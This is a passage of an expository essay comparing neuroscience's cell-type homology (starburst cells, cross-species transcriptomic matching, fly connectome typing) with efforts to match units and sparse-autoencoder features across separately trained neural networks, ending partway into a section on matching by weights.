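# Matching features across neural networks as a substitute for cell-type homology

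## What does neuroscience gain from conserved cell types that artificial networks lack?

Neuroscientists sort neurons into cell types, which are classes of cells that share a regulatory identity (roughly, the same set of gene-controlling proteins) and recur across individuals and often across species. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models and image classifiers, also consist of many small units, often called neurons, but nobody has sorted these into types that recur across networks. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have tried to match parts across networks in other ways. They compare what single units respond to, how whole layers arrange the same inputs, or which "features" a second, smaller network extracts from the first. Whether such matches could replace cell types depends on what cell types do for neuroscience.

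### The starburst cell

The starburst amacrine cell, for example, is an interneuron that connects other neurons within the retina. *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop* explains that it is named for its dendrites, the branches on which it receives input, which radiate from the cell body in all directions. These dendrites respond best to motion outward from the cell body. They release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, onto certain ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. Each of these ganglion cells receives strong inhibition when an object moves one way and weak inhibition when it moves the opposite way, so it fires mainly for one direction of motion.

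Physiologists worked this out in rabbits and mice. In primates, they had looked for direction-selective retinal cells for decades without finding any, until Kim, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, recorded from starburst cells in the macaque. They knew what to look for, so they picked out small, round cell bodies about 8 micrometres across, recorded from them, filled them with dye, and confirmed that each was a starburst cell by the shape of its dendrites. They then showed the cells expanding and contracting rings. On average, the response to inward motion was about a quarter of the response to outward motion, the same bias as in the mouse and the rabbit.

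Other parts of the rodent and rabbit account did not hold in macaques. One proposal for those animals is that starburst cells get their outward bias by inhibiting each other through GABA, which gives each cell an antagonistic surround, a ring around the centre of its visual field where light has the opposite effect. When Kim and colleagues blocked the relevant GABA receptors in macaques, the surround barely changed. When they weakened the surround at an earlier stage of the retina, the outward bias disappeared. They also found one type of ON–OFF direction-selective ganglion cell (a cell that responds when light comes on and when it goes off), which made up about 1.5% of ganglion cells, whereas other mammals have four types that make up about 12%.

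These comparisons are meaningful only if laboratories can agree that they are studying the same kind of cell. A researcher who knows what a starburst cell looks like can find one in an animal that nobody has recorded from, and may discover that it behaves unexpectedly. Being able to identify a cell type also lets researchers remove or alter it. *A segregated cortical stream for retinal direction selectivity* reports that adult mice lost the reflex of following a moving scene after researchers used a genetic marker to kill their starburst cells. *Defining morphologically and genetically distinct GABAergic/cholinergic amacrine cell subtypes* found that removing either of two related cell types from zebrafish larvae made their eye movements in response to drifting stripes rarer but did not stop them. *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*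 (Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the starburst dendrites of mice were made non-directional, the ganglion cells downstream stayed direction-selective. This result is a problem for the simple version of the textbook account because both concern the same cell type.

### Units, layers and a reordering

An artificial network passes numbers through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum to get its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A layer's activations for one input form its activation vector, and each unit is one coordinate of that vector. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs are good. A number called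 the network seed fixes the starting weights, so runs with different seeds begin and end with different weights.

Katyal, Parent and Alicea (2021), in *Connectionism, Complexity, and Living Systems*, describe the units of a standard network as generic cell types, with no functional difference between one cell and another. Units in an ordinary layer differ only in their weights, so they lack the differences in shape and chemistry that distinguish a starburst cell from its neighbours.

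One consequence is that a unit's position in the layer carries no information. Suppose a network has two inputs, three hidden units with ReLU and no biases, and one output. For the input (2, 1) it computes:

| Unit | Incoming weights | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution to output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

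The output is 4 − 1 + 9 = 12. If unit 3 moves to the top of the list and keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the activation vector changes from (2, 1, 3) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 9 + 4 − 1, which is still 12. The same holds for every other input, because the output is a sum and the order of its terms does not matter. In matrix form, the network computes W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ hold the incoming and outgoing weights and η is the nonlinearity. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then W₂Pᵀη(PW₁x) = W₂η(W₁x). This is because η acts on each unit separately, so η(PW₁x) = Pη(W₁x), and Pᵀ then undoes P. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

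The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512 factorial ways, a number with 1,167 digits, and ordinary training favours none of these orders. According to Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, the starting weights determine which unit ends up with which job. So "unit 512" in one network has only its number in common with "unit 512" in another. Bürgin and colleagues also study ways to change this, including fixing some of the weights in advance, identically in every run, so that one unit can take on a given job more easily than another. This is a little like giving the units a genome, though engineers have to add it. It does not always work, because two units can differ formally and still be interchangeable on the inputs that the network actually receives.

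Reordering units is the mildest of the changes that leave a network's output the same. In the example, a designer could also replace unit 3 with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are 1 and 2, double its incoming weights and halve its outgoing one, or add two new units that cancel each other exactly. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out the effects of such changes for networks with one hidden layer. They found pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function, even though the similarities between activation vectors for different inputs in one network are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. So networks that behave identically may not share a set of parts that can be matched.

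### Features and sparse autoencoders

Describing an activation vector unit by unit means choosing a basis, a set of axes that define its coordinates. Other axes would work as well geometrically, since rotating them preserves every distance between points. In a layer with ReLU, however, a rotation generally changes what the layer computes, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special in this way. By contrast, transformers, the usual architecture of language models, have a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that one can in principle rotate the stream's coordinates, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the network's function. The problem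 here is therefore more than how the units are numbered, since a rotation can turn any one unit into a mixture of all the others.

In practice, training leaves the axes slightly special even there. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model with twelve others by pairing each unit with its most correlated counterpart. On sentences not used for the pairing, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny but appeared in all twelve model comparisons. A unit's number still doesn't identify its counterpart in another model, so de Varda and colleagues had to search for each one.

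Many interpretability researchers therefore look for features instead of units. A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents one property of the input. It need not line up with a single unit. In a layer with three units, for example, a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) combines the first two units and excludes the third. Its strength in the activation vector (2, 1, 3) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

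The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. In the notation of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), it works in two steps:

- The encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of non-negative numbers, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), most of them zero.
- The decoder rebuilds the vector from that list, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

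Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ, while either a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of non-zero entries low. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, the vector that one feature adds to the reconstruction, scaled by the feature's strength. If two features are active, one at strength 5 with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one at strength 3 with direction (0, 0, 1), and the constant b_dec is zero, the reconstruction is (3, 4, 3). Together, the directions form the SAE's dictionary, which typically has many more directions than the layer has units.

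An SAE doesn't label the features it finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the dictionary is arbitrary, so a feature's index can't be used to match it across networks, just as a unit's index can't. If two real features always occur together in the data, reconstruction can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the dictionary's directions as candidate estimates of a network's features that still need checking.

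To compare two directions u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. This works for two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, because both dictionaries use the same coordinates. It can be badly misleading across networks. In the three-unit example, reordering the units changed the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between these vectors is only 0.48, even though the feature and the function the network computes are unchanged. To compare features in separately trained networks, researchers have to either run the same inputs through both and compare when the features are active, or first find a map between the two sets of coordinates.

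### What full access leaves out

Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, lists the advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and collect more responses whenever they need them. They can also read every connection and its strength. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which leaves about 1,000 distinct units to study in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can see what causes a chosen unit to respond by constructing, from random noise, an input that activates it as strongly as possible. They can also delete units or edit single weights.

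The last advantage on the list, that everyone can study the exact same network, matters most for this subject. Two neuroscientists can rarely study the same neuron, since electrodes come out and animals die. By contrast, Olah and collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 in "canonical InceptionV1" is a car detector, and they share thousands of such reference points.

But 4c:447 identifies a unit in one particular file of weights, which is why the word "canonical" is needed. If InceptionV1 is retrained from another seed, the unit at that address could have any function. Cell types let neuroscientists avoid the limitation that Olah describes. Kim and colleagues did not need the rabbit cells that earlier laboratories had recorded from, because a macaque cell of the same type would do. Interpretability researchers have perfect access to an individual network but no agreed way to identify the same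 part in another one.

How much this matters depends on the goal. If millions of people use one released set of weights, a finding about that network is valuable even if it applies to no other, unlike a finding about one mouse. The finding still loses that value when the developer replaces the network, and more data from the old network would not prevent this. On the related problem of explanation, Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that scientists can see everything in an artificial network and still lack a satisfying account of how it works, so "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck".

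### Ancestors and copies

In biology, homology is the sameness of a part in two organisms because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Convergence is likeness that arose independently. The arm bones in bird and bat wings are homologous because the last common ancestor of birds and bats had those bones. That ancestor did not fly, so flight in birds and bats is convergent.

Similar function is weak evidence of homology. *The vertebrate retina*, a review of how retinal circuits evolved, reports signs of starburst-type cells in all vertebrates. Fish and salamanders also have direction-selective ganglion cells, but how these relate to the mammalian circuits is unknown. For networks, it is safer to start with the neutral term "correspondence", which means any pairing of units, features or groups of directions in two networks, whatever explains it.

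Researchers look for correspondences in four quite different situations, each with a rough parallel in biology:

| Comparison | What changes | Rough parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An SAE retrained on one network | The SAE's seed | Measuring one brain again |
| A second network of the same architecture | The network's seed | Another individual |
| A network of another architecture | The design, the weights and often the training data | Another species |
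| A fine-tuned copy | Extra training from the same weights | A descendant |

Comparisons between networks only loosely parallel comparisons between animals. Retraining an SAE on the same network repeats a measurement more cleanly than any biologist can, because the network does not change between runs and any disagreement must come from the SAE. Two networks trained from different seeds resemble two individuals of a species because they share a design and usually training data, but they have no equivalent of the shared genes that direct the development of cell types in two mice. Two architectures may have no common ancestor in the sense that two species do.

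The one case of literal descent is a fine-tuned copy, which is a finished network trained further on new data. Unit 512 in the copy began as unit 512 in the original, so the matching number shows a common origin, although the unit's function may have changed since.

If you compare two networks by training one SAE on each, both the network and the SAE differ. When a third of the features have no match in the other network, the networks may really differ, or the mismatch may come from retraining the SAE, which can change the features even on the same network. You can only distinguish these explanations by also comparing SAEs trained separately on a single network.

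### Five tests for a substitute

The starburst work suggests five tests for whether a matched feature can fill the role of a cell type. Biologists have no official list of such tests, and someone else might draw up a different one.

1. Researchers find it again on re-measurement. A second SAE, trained on the same activations with a different SAE seed, should contain it. Chance needs a baseline here, because the best match among thousands of directions will always look fairly good. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, provides one by running the same matching on two random dictionaries of the same size.

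2. It is a distinct kind and not an arbitrary cut. Kim and colleagues sorted about 97% of the macaque's ganglion cells into 19 types by shape and spacing, and that number is close to what other laboratories got by clustering cells on gene activity. The direction-selective type also tiles the retina, each cell covering its own patch with little overlap, which one would not expect of a category that someone had made up. SAE features start with a handicap on this test, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

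3. It occurs across networks: in other seeds at least, and preferably in other architectures. Claims that features do recur in this way are common.

4. Researchers can identify it without presupposing the function they want to explain. Had Kim and colleagues defined a starburst cell as an amacrine cell with an outward bias, their main finding would have been true by definition. They went by the cell body and the dendrites. (They did use electrical responses to rule out some look-alikes, so the separation was not perfect.) The "hunger neurons" of the hypothalamus are another good case. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes them as a molecularly defined type, named after a protein, and it took experiments to show that stimulating them makes an animal eat. With features this is harder, since the obvious way to match two of them is by the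 inputs that activate them. Having done that, one cannot then announce that they respond to the same inputs.

5. What researchers learn about one instance holds for others. This is the point of having types at all, and even starburst cells pass it only in part. The outward bias carried over from mouse and rabbit to macaque, and the proposed role of GABA in producing it did not. A substitute can't reasonably be held to a higher standard than that, but knowledge of a feature in one network should at least make for better guesses about its partner in the next.

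## How do biologists decide that cells in two species are the same type?

Kim and colleagues recognised starburst cells in the macaque mainly by their shape. Shape is good evidence, but unrelated cells can evolve to look alike, and cells that descend from the same ancestral type can come to differ in shape, wiring and behaviour. Biologists who compare species want a criterion that still works when cells have diverged in these ways, and many look for it in the proteins that control a cell's genes.

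### The core regulatory complex

Nearly all the cells in an animal carry the same genes but use different ones. A cell uses, or "expresses", a gene by copying it into RNA, usually to make a protein. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. Under the evolutionary definition, a cell type's identity lies in its core regulatory complex, a small set of transcription factors that together switch on the genes for the cell's other traits, such as its shape, transmitter and ion channels.

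New cell types arise when an existing type splits. *Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations*, a review, explains that the new type has a new complex of transcription factors, at least one of them new. The two types can then evolve separately, because a mutation can change gene use in one without affecting the other. Cells in two species count as the same type if they descend from one type in the common ancestor. The main evidence for this is a shared complex, though the genes it controls can change.

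The roundworm C. elegans, whose neurons fall into 118 classes, offers some support for this picture. *In silico analysis of the transcriptional regulatory logic of neuronal identity specification* reports a search, among the genes that each class uses, for short DNA sequences that particular transcription factors bind. The search found candidate controlling factors for 117 of the classes. Many of these factors seem to act directly on the whole batch of genes that defines a neuron type. These are predictions, though, and a binding site near a gene does not prove that the factor controls it.

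*Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* (Bakken, Jorstad and colleagues, 2021) gives a mammalian example. Chandelier cells are inhibitory neurons that contact other neurons where the axon, the output fibre, begins. Basket cells are closely related but have a different shape. The activity of 357 genes distinguished chandelier cells from basket cells in at least one of the three species, but only 25 genes did so in all three. Three of those 25 are transcription factors, and one of them, RORA, also showed high activity at its binding sites in the chandelier cells of every species.

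We would expect this if a small core stayed the same while the rest changed. The contrast between 357 and 25 probably exaggerates the change, since some genes may have narrowly passed the statistical threshold in one species and narrowly missed it in another. Showing that chandelier cells need RORA would require an experiment that removes it.

Nothing in an artificial unit plays the part of this complex, since further training can change any of its weights.

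### From RNA counts to matched types

Researchers can rarely watch a regulatory complex at work, so they measure RNA and infer the rest. (*Open Frontiers in Neural Cell Type Investigations* cautions that RNA levels do not always predict what a regulatory programme does.) The details vary between laboratories, but the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Extract cell nuclei from the tissue and sequence the RNA in each one separately. This gives a table with one row per nucleus and one column per gene.
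2. Cluster the nuclei of each species by the similarity of their RNA, which gives a provisional list of types for that species.
3. Keep only the genes that have a counterpart in every species. Two genes are orthologues if they descend from a single gene in the last common ancestor, and researchers usually keep those with exactly one orthologue in each species.
4. Merge the tables. A mouse neuron differs from a human neuron in many genes whatever its type, so the software looks for groups of genes that rise and fall together in both species. It uses these to place all the nuclei in a common space. If this works, a human chandelier cell ends up closer to a mouse chandelier cell than to a human basket cell.
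5. Cluster the merged data and see which of the provisional types land in the same clusters.
6. Check the matches against properties that the clustering did not use, such as shape, electrical behaviour and wiring.

Step 5 needs a measure of overlap. Suppose the merged data fall into three clusters, and the nuclei of one human type and two mouse types spread over them like this:

| Provisional type | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C |
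| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human H | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Mouse M1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Mouse M2 | 5% | 25% | 70% |

Biologists can score the overlap between two types simply by taking the smaller of the two percentages in each cluster and adding up these smaller values. For H and M1 this gives 80 + 10 + 0 = 90%, and for H and M2 it gives 5 + 10 + 0 = 15%, so H matches M1. Real types often overlap moderately with several neighbours, and biologists then have to decide whether to merge them.

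Artificial networks have no genes, so the nearest equivalent of step 3 is to compare units by their responses to the same inputs. But researchers want to explain those responses, and once they have used them to match units, similar responses in the matched units are no longer an independent finding. A cell's RNA, by contrast, is at least one step removed from what the cell does in a circuit.

That distance makes step 6 a real test, because its prediction could fail. Bakken and colleagues applied it to Betz cells, very large neurons in the primate motor cortex that send axons to the spinal cord. They recorded from neurons in tissue slices, then sequenced the RNA of some of them. All seven cells with the RNA of Betz cells (four human, three macaque) had the electrical signature that marks the corresponding broad class in mice, and none of the five comparison cells did. This matches the prediction,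 though the sample is tiny.

The same recordings also showed differences within the matched class. During ten seconds of steady current, the mouse neurons' firing sped up moderately, while the primate neurons paused early and then fired much faster. The two RNA clusters that contained Betz cells also contained neurons without the Betz shape, so the type defined by RNA is not quite the same as the type anatomists named.

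Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021) combined checks of this kind on a much larger scale in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* and found that RNA types help explain the cells' anatomy and physiology. They also acknowledge that rigorous definitions of "neuron type" have "remained surprisingly elusive" after more than a century of use.

### How finely types match

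Bakken and colleagues profiled more than 450,000 nuclei and found about 100 cell types in each of their three species. To match cell types across all three, they had to group these into 45 broader consensus types, including 24 types of inhibitory neurons and 13 of excitatory neurons.

Bakken and colleagues defined their 45 consensus types in a way that ensures each one occurs in humans, marmosets and mice. To get the inhibitory types, for instance, they split the merged data into many small clusters and then combined these until every cluster contained nuclei from all the species. The number 45 therefore measures how finely the cells can be divided while every cluster still includes all the species, not how many types evolution has preserved.

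A classification test gives more information about the quality of the matches. Software learns to tell cell types apart in one species, then sorts cells from either the same species or another one. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means guessing. For distinctive inhibitory types such as chandelier cells, the average score was 0.99 within a species and 0.88 across species. For some closely related subtypes, it was 0.84 within a species but 0.50 across species, no better than guessing.

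Suresh, Crow and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, found much the same pattern among more closely related species. They used 574,156 nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, a region on the side of the brain, in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. They sorted the cells into 24 subclasses, which matched almost perfectly across the five species. Below that level, many clusters resembled several others. They therefore began with the clear matches and assigned each ambiguous cluster to the group containing most of the clusters it closely resembled. This reduced 594 clusters to 86 cross-species groups. All five species shared 57 of these groups, and those 57 contained more than 80% of each species' clusters.

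Leaving out one gene at a time hardly changed the grouping, so no single gene was responsible for it. This test doesn't show whether a different algorithm would also have produced 57 groups.

Cells of a matched type can still differ a good deal between species. Suresh and colleagues found that 3,383 of 14,131 genes, or 24%, had extensively different expression patterns in humans and the other primates. In the motor cortex, humans and marmosets shared on average 39% of the genes that mark a neuronal subclass, and each shared 27% with mice. The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons also differs. Bakken and colleagues found that it was about 2:1 in humans, 3:1 in marmosets and 5:1 in mice.

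Between more distantly related species, even some broad groups stop matching. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compared the visual cortex of the mouse with that of the grey short-tailed opossum, a marsupial whose lineage split from the mouse's some 160 to 180 million years ago. Most subclasses matched well, except for the intratelencephalic neurons, which are excitatory cells whose axons stay within the cortex. In mice these fall into four subclasses, each corresponding to a layer or pair of layers. In opossums they vary continuously and lack the usual layer markers, so Gorzek and Trachtenberg had to divide them into four groups by clustering alone. Two of these groups resembled the mouse subclasses of layers 4 and 6, and the other two had no consistent counterpart.

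Poor data could produce the same result, so Gorzek and Trachtenberg checked for it. When they restricted the analysis to one-to-one orthologues, the subclasses separated about as well within each species, and noise in the opossum data did not explain the gradient. However, the tissue came from only two opossums, and comparing two living species cannot show which lineage changed. The common ancestor may have had the continuum, with distinct types evolving later in the mouse lineage, or it may have had distinct types that became a continuum in the opossum lineage.

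### How much depends on the method

The choice of software can determine whether cells match at all. In *Mapping single-cell atlases throughout Metazoa unravels cell type evolution*, Tarashansky, Musser and colleagues (2021) tested five widely used methods by matching cells from frog and zebrafish embryos, based on one-to-one orthologues. All five produced almost no alignment between the species. The team's method, SAMap, recovered 26 of the 27 pairs that biologists expected from the embryos' development.

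SAMap has two main advantages over the older methods. First, it accepts many-to-many relations between genes, which matter because genes often duplicate during evolution and a copy may take over the original's role. For 565 genes, expression was markedly more similar to that of a copy in the other species than to that of the true orthologue. Second, SAMap compares whole neighbourhoods of similar cells, whereas other methods compare individual cells. When Tarashansky and colleagues restricted SAMap to one-to-one orthologues, it still found similar but weaker matches, so in this case most of the improvement came from the way it joins the data sets.

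One of the pairs shows why the evolutionary definition does not rely on a cell's origin in the embryo. Frog and zebrafish embryos both have a hatching gland, but it develops from the outer layer in frogs and the middle layer in zebrafish. SAMap still paired the two glands, and both depend on the same transcription factor, klf17.

Tarashansky and colleagues also ran a control that anyone matching units or features across neural networks could copy. They deleted one cell type at a time from one species and checked what its partner in the other species then matched. The partner usually matched a close relative of the deleted type, with a score barely above the detection threshold. When they removed the frog's neural crest cells, for example, the zebrafish's neural crest cells matched the frog tissue that forms the inner ear. A matching method will often return a match even when the true partner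 is absent, so the strength of a match matters as well as its rank.

Matching cell types across species is also partly circular. To learn which genes have changed in chandelier cells, biologists must first decide which cells are chandelier cells, and that decision assumes that the genes used to identify them have not changed much. Some newer methods estimate the matches and the changes together in a single statistical model. This makes the assumption about how much change is likely explicit, but does not remove it.

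### Homologous neurons with different jobs

Biologists may be able to infer little about a cell's function even from a secure match. Sea slugs provide the clearest cases, because many of their neurons are so large and distinctive that researchers can recognise the same individual cell in every animal. In *Homology and Homoplasy of Swimming Behaviors and Neural Circuits in the Nudipleura*, Newcomb, Sakurai and colleagues review how such neurons contribute to swimming in different species. Researchers identify a homologous neuron mainly by its anatomy, including the path of its axon, and by its chemistry.

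Tritonia diomedea escapes predators by bending its body up and down. Six of the ten neurons that generate this rhythm are dorsal swim interneurons. Melibe leonina also has dorsal swim interneurons, but it swims by bending left and right, and a different set of neurons generates that rhythm. Its dorsal swim interneurons do not fire in time with the movement. They can start a bout of swimming, and silencing them can interrupt one, so they influence the circuit from outside. In two species that do not swim, the homologous neurons excite a cell that probably speeds up crawling.

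Homologous neurons can have different roles even in species that behave alike. Dendronotus iris and Melibe both swim from side to side, but they use the homologous neuron swim interneuron 1 differently. In Melibe, this neuron and its partners on the other side of the brain inhibit one another, which helps to produce the alternation between left and right. In Dendronotus, it neither inhibits the neurons on the other side nor receives inhibition from them. It fires irregularly during swimming and is not part of the circuit that generates the rhythm. Newcomb and colleagues leave open whether the two species inherited this style of swimming or evolved it separately.

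In other cases, a neuron has kept the same job for a very long time. According to *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, a pair of serotonin-releasing neurons called the metacerebral cells controls the start of feeding in every species studied from a large group of snails and slugs. The pair dates back to the group's last common ancestor, more than 380 million years ago. Homology is therefore a good reason to guess that two neurons do the same job, but biologists still have to test the guess in each species.

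### Types in two fly brains

Differences between species are perhaps unsurprising, so a stricter test is whether types recur between individuals of one species. This is closer to comparing two neural networks that differ only in their random seed. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined this in fruit flies with two connectomes, which are maps of neurons and their connections made from electron microscope images. The hemibrain connectome covers about half of one female's brain, and earlier researchers had used it to propose 5,235 types based on shape. The FlyWire connectome covers the whole brain of another female, with 139,255 neurons.

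Schlegel and colleagues treated each hemibrain type as a prediction that the same type would appear in the second fly. They found 56% of the types without difficulty and another 13% after merging or splitting types. They could not reliably find the remaining 32%.

Schlegel and colleagues estimate that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a neuron of very similar shape in FlyWire, so missing cells don't explain the missing types. The problem was how neurons had been divided into types. Part of the failure came from hemibrain neurons that had lost branches at the edge of the imaged volume, which made them harder to assign to a type. But most of it seems to have happened because researchers had only one brain to look at and mistook the peculiarities of one fly for differences between types.

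Schlegel and colleagues responded by defining a cell type as a group of neurons that each resemble the matching neurons in a second brain more closely than any other neuron in their own. In practice, they look for the smallest clusters that contain roughly equal numbers of neurons from all three available hemispheres, two from FlyWire and one from the hemibrain. The comparison between animals thus determines how finely to divide the cells, so nobody has to pick the number of clusters in advance.

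They tried this on 897 neurons from a region involved in navigation, ignoring the old labels. The 146 hemibrain types became 114. Of these, 44% corresponded to a single old type, while 33% mixed neurons from several old types in new combinations. Those mixtures are a problem for the common policy of splitting types finely at first and merging them later if necessary, because merging can remove a boundary between types but cannot redraw one that is in the wrong place.

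Strong connections between matched types were reliable. If two types shared more than ten synapses in one hemisphere, the connection appeared in the other hemispheres more than 90% of the time. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere. Cells of the same type could also differ in number and inputs between the two flies. FlyWire has nearly 2,600 Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, in each hemisphere, while the hemibrain has 1,917. In the subtype that accounts for most of the difference, each FlyWire cell receives input from about six kinds of odour channel, compared with about nine in the hemibrain.

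Male and female flies also share most of their cell types. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) count 8,069 types that are alike in both sexes (about 94% of the total), 138 that occur in both but differ, 289 that occur only in males and 71 that occur only in females.

### Biological types against the five tests

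If cell types are the standard for matched features, it is only fair to put cell types themselves through the five tests.

Cell types defined by RNA hold up well, at least at a coarse level, when researchers measure them another way. Bakken and colleagues clustered some nuclei by methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, without using RNA. The resulting groups matched RNA types either one to one or one level up the hierarchy. Methylation produced far fewer groups, though, with 31 in humans compared with roughly 100 from RNA.

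Some cell types are more distinct than others. Chandelier cells are easy to tell apart from other neurons, but the opossum's intratelencephalic neurons don't divide cleanly into types, so any boundary drawn among them is partly a matter of convention. Broad groups of cells recur in species separated by tens of millions of years of evolution, but many finer types do not recur even from one fly to another.

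Cell types do best on the test of being identified without reference to function, because biologists can measure a neuron's RNA and trace its axon without knowing what the neuron contributes to behaviour. But Schlegel and colleagues settled some difficult matches by comparing the neurons' connections, so any later finding that those neurons have similar wiring partly reflects how they were matched.

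Findings about a cell in one species can carry over to its match in another, as they do for the metacerebral cells, but they carry over poorly for swim interneuron 1. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject SAE features merely because a third of them fail to recur, or because matched features sometimes have different functions. But when fine cell types fail to match, biologists can use broader groups that match almost perfectly, and they can recognise a cell by something other than its activity. Feature matching needs some version of both to substitute for cell-type homology in neural networks.

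## Do individual neurons match across separately trained networks?

A unit's number is arbitrary, but two separately trained networks could contain the same units under different numbers. If so, researchers could match units by their behaviour, and each matched pair would be the simplest substitute for a shared cell type. Researchers have looked for such pairs since at least 2015 and have found some, but in most layers only a minority of units have a good match, and in language models only a small minority do.

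### Four copies of an image classifier

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier, closely based on AlexNet, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their network seed and were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). Their first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each filter scans the whole picture. Li and colleagues counted each filter as one unit.

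They ran the same images through the networks and computed the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another. Correlation is 1 when one unit's activation is an increasing linear function of the other's, and 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores how strongly the units respond, which is useful because similar units can differ a lot in strength. One second-layer unit that detects horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the other networks averaged about 27.

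Li and colleagues then paired the units in two ways. In "semi-matching", each unit in the first network takes its most correlated unit in the second, even if another unit has already taken it. In one-to-one matching, no two units can share a partner, and the aim is to make the total correlation as high as possible. The two can disagree even in a tiny example:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
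| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Semi-matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. If a one-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, the total can't exceed 1.5. The best one-to-one matching pairs A1 with its second-best match, B2, along with A2–B1 and A3–B3, for a total of 1.9.

With three units you can simply check all six matchings, but with hundreds you can't. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all:

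1. Turn the correlations into costs by subtracting each from the highest value, 0.9. The rows become (0, 0.1, 0.8), (0.1, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.6).
2. Subtract the smallest entry of each row from that row, then do the same for each column. This gives (0, 0.1, 0.7), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0, 0). Every complete matching uses exactly one entry from each row and column, so all of them get cheaper by the same amount and the best one stays the best.
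3. Look for a complete matching that uses only zeros. There isn't one yet, because A1 and A2 both have their only zero under B1.
4. Create another zero by subtracting 0.1 from the first two rows and adding 0.1 to the first column. The table is now (0, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 0, 0), and A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 costs nothing. No entry is negative, so no matching can be cheaper.

(Li and colleagues name a different algorithm, Hopcroft–Karp, for the same task.)

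The algorithm always returns a complete matching, whether or not the units have real counterparts. It matches A3 with B3, at a correlation of only 0.3, because A3's better partners add more to the total correlation when matched with other units. Li and colleagues suspect that this happened in their networks too. If one network has six units for faces and another has five, the algorithm has to match the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

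So a matching needs to be compared with chance. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) makes this comparison for inputs that unfold over time. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to match features across several models that processed the same episodes of the sitcom *Friends*. Activations drift slowly over an episode, so unrelated features can correlate by accident. The test shifts all of one model's activations in time by the same amount, recomputes the matching, and repeats this for many shifts. The original matching is significant only if few of the shifted ones score as high.

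Li and colleagues found that 17% of first-layer units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. This threshold is lenient, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. The result doesn't seem to depend on using correlation as the measure. When they repeated the pairing with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relations, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

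### Matching by weights

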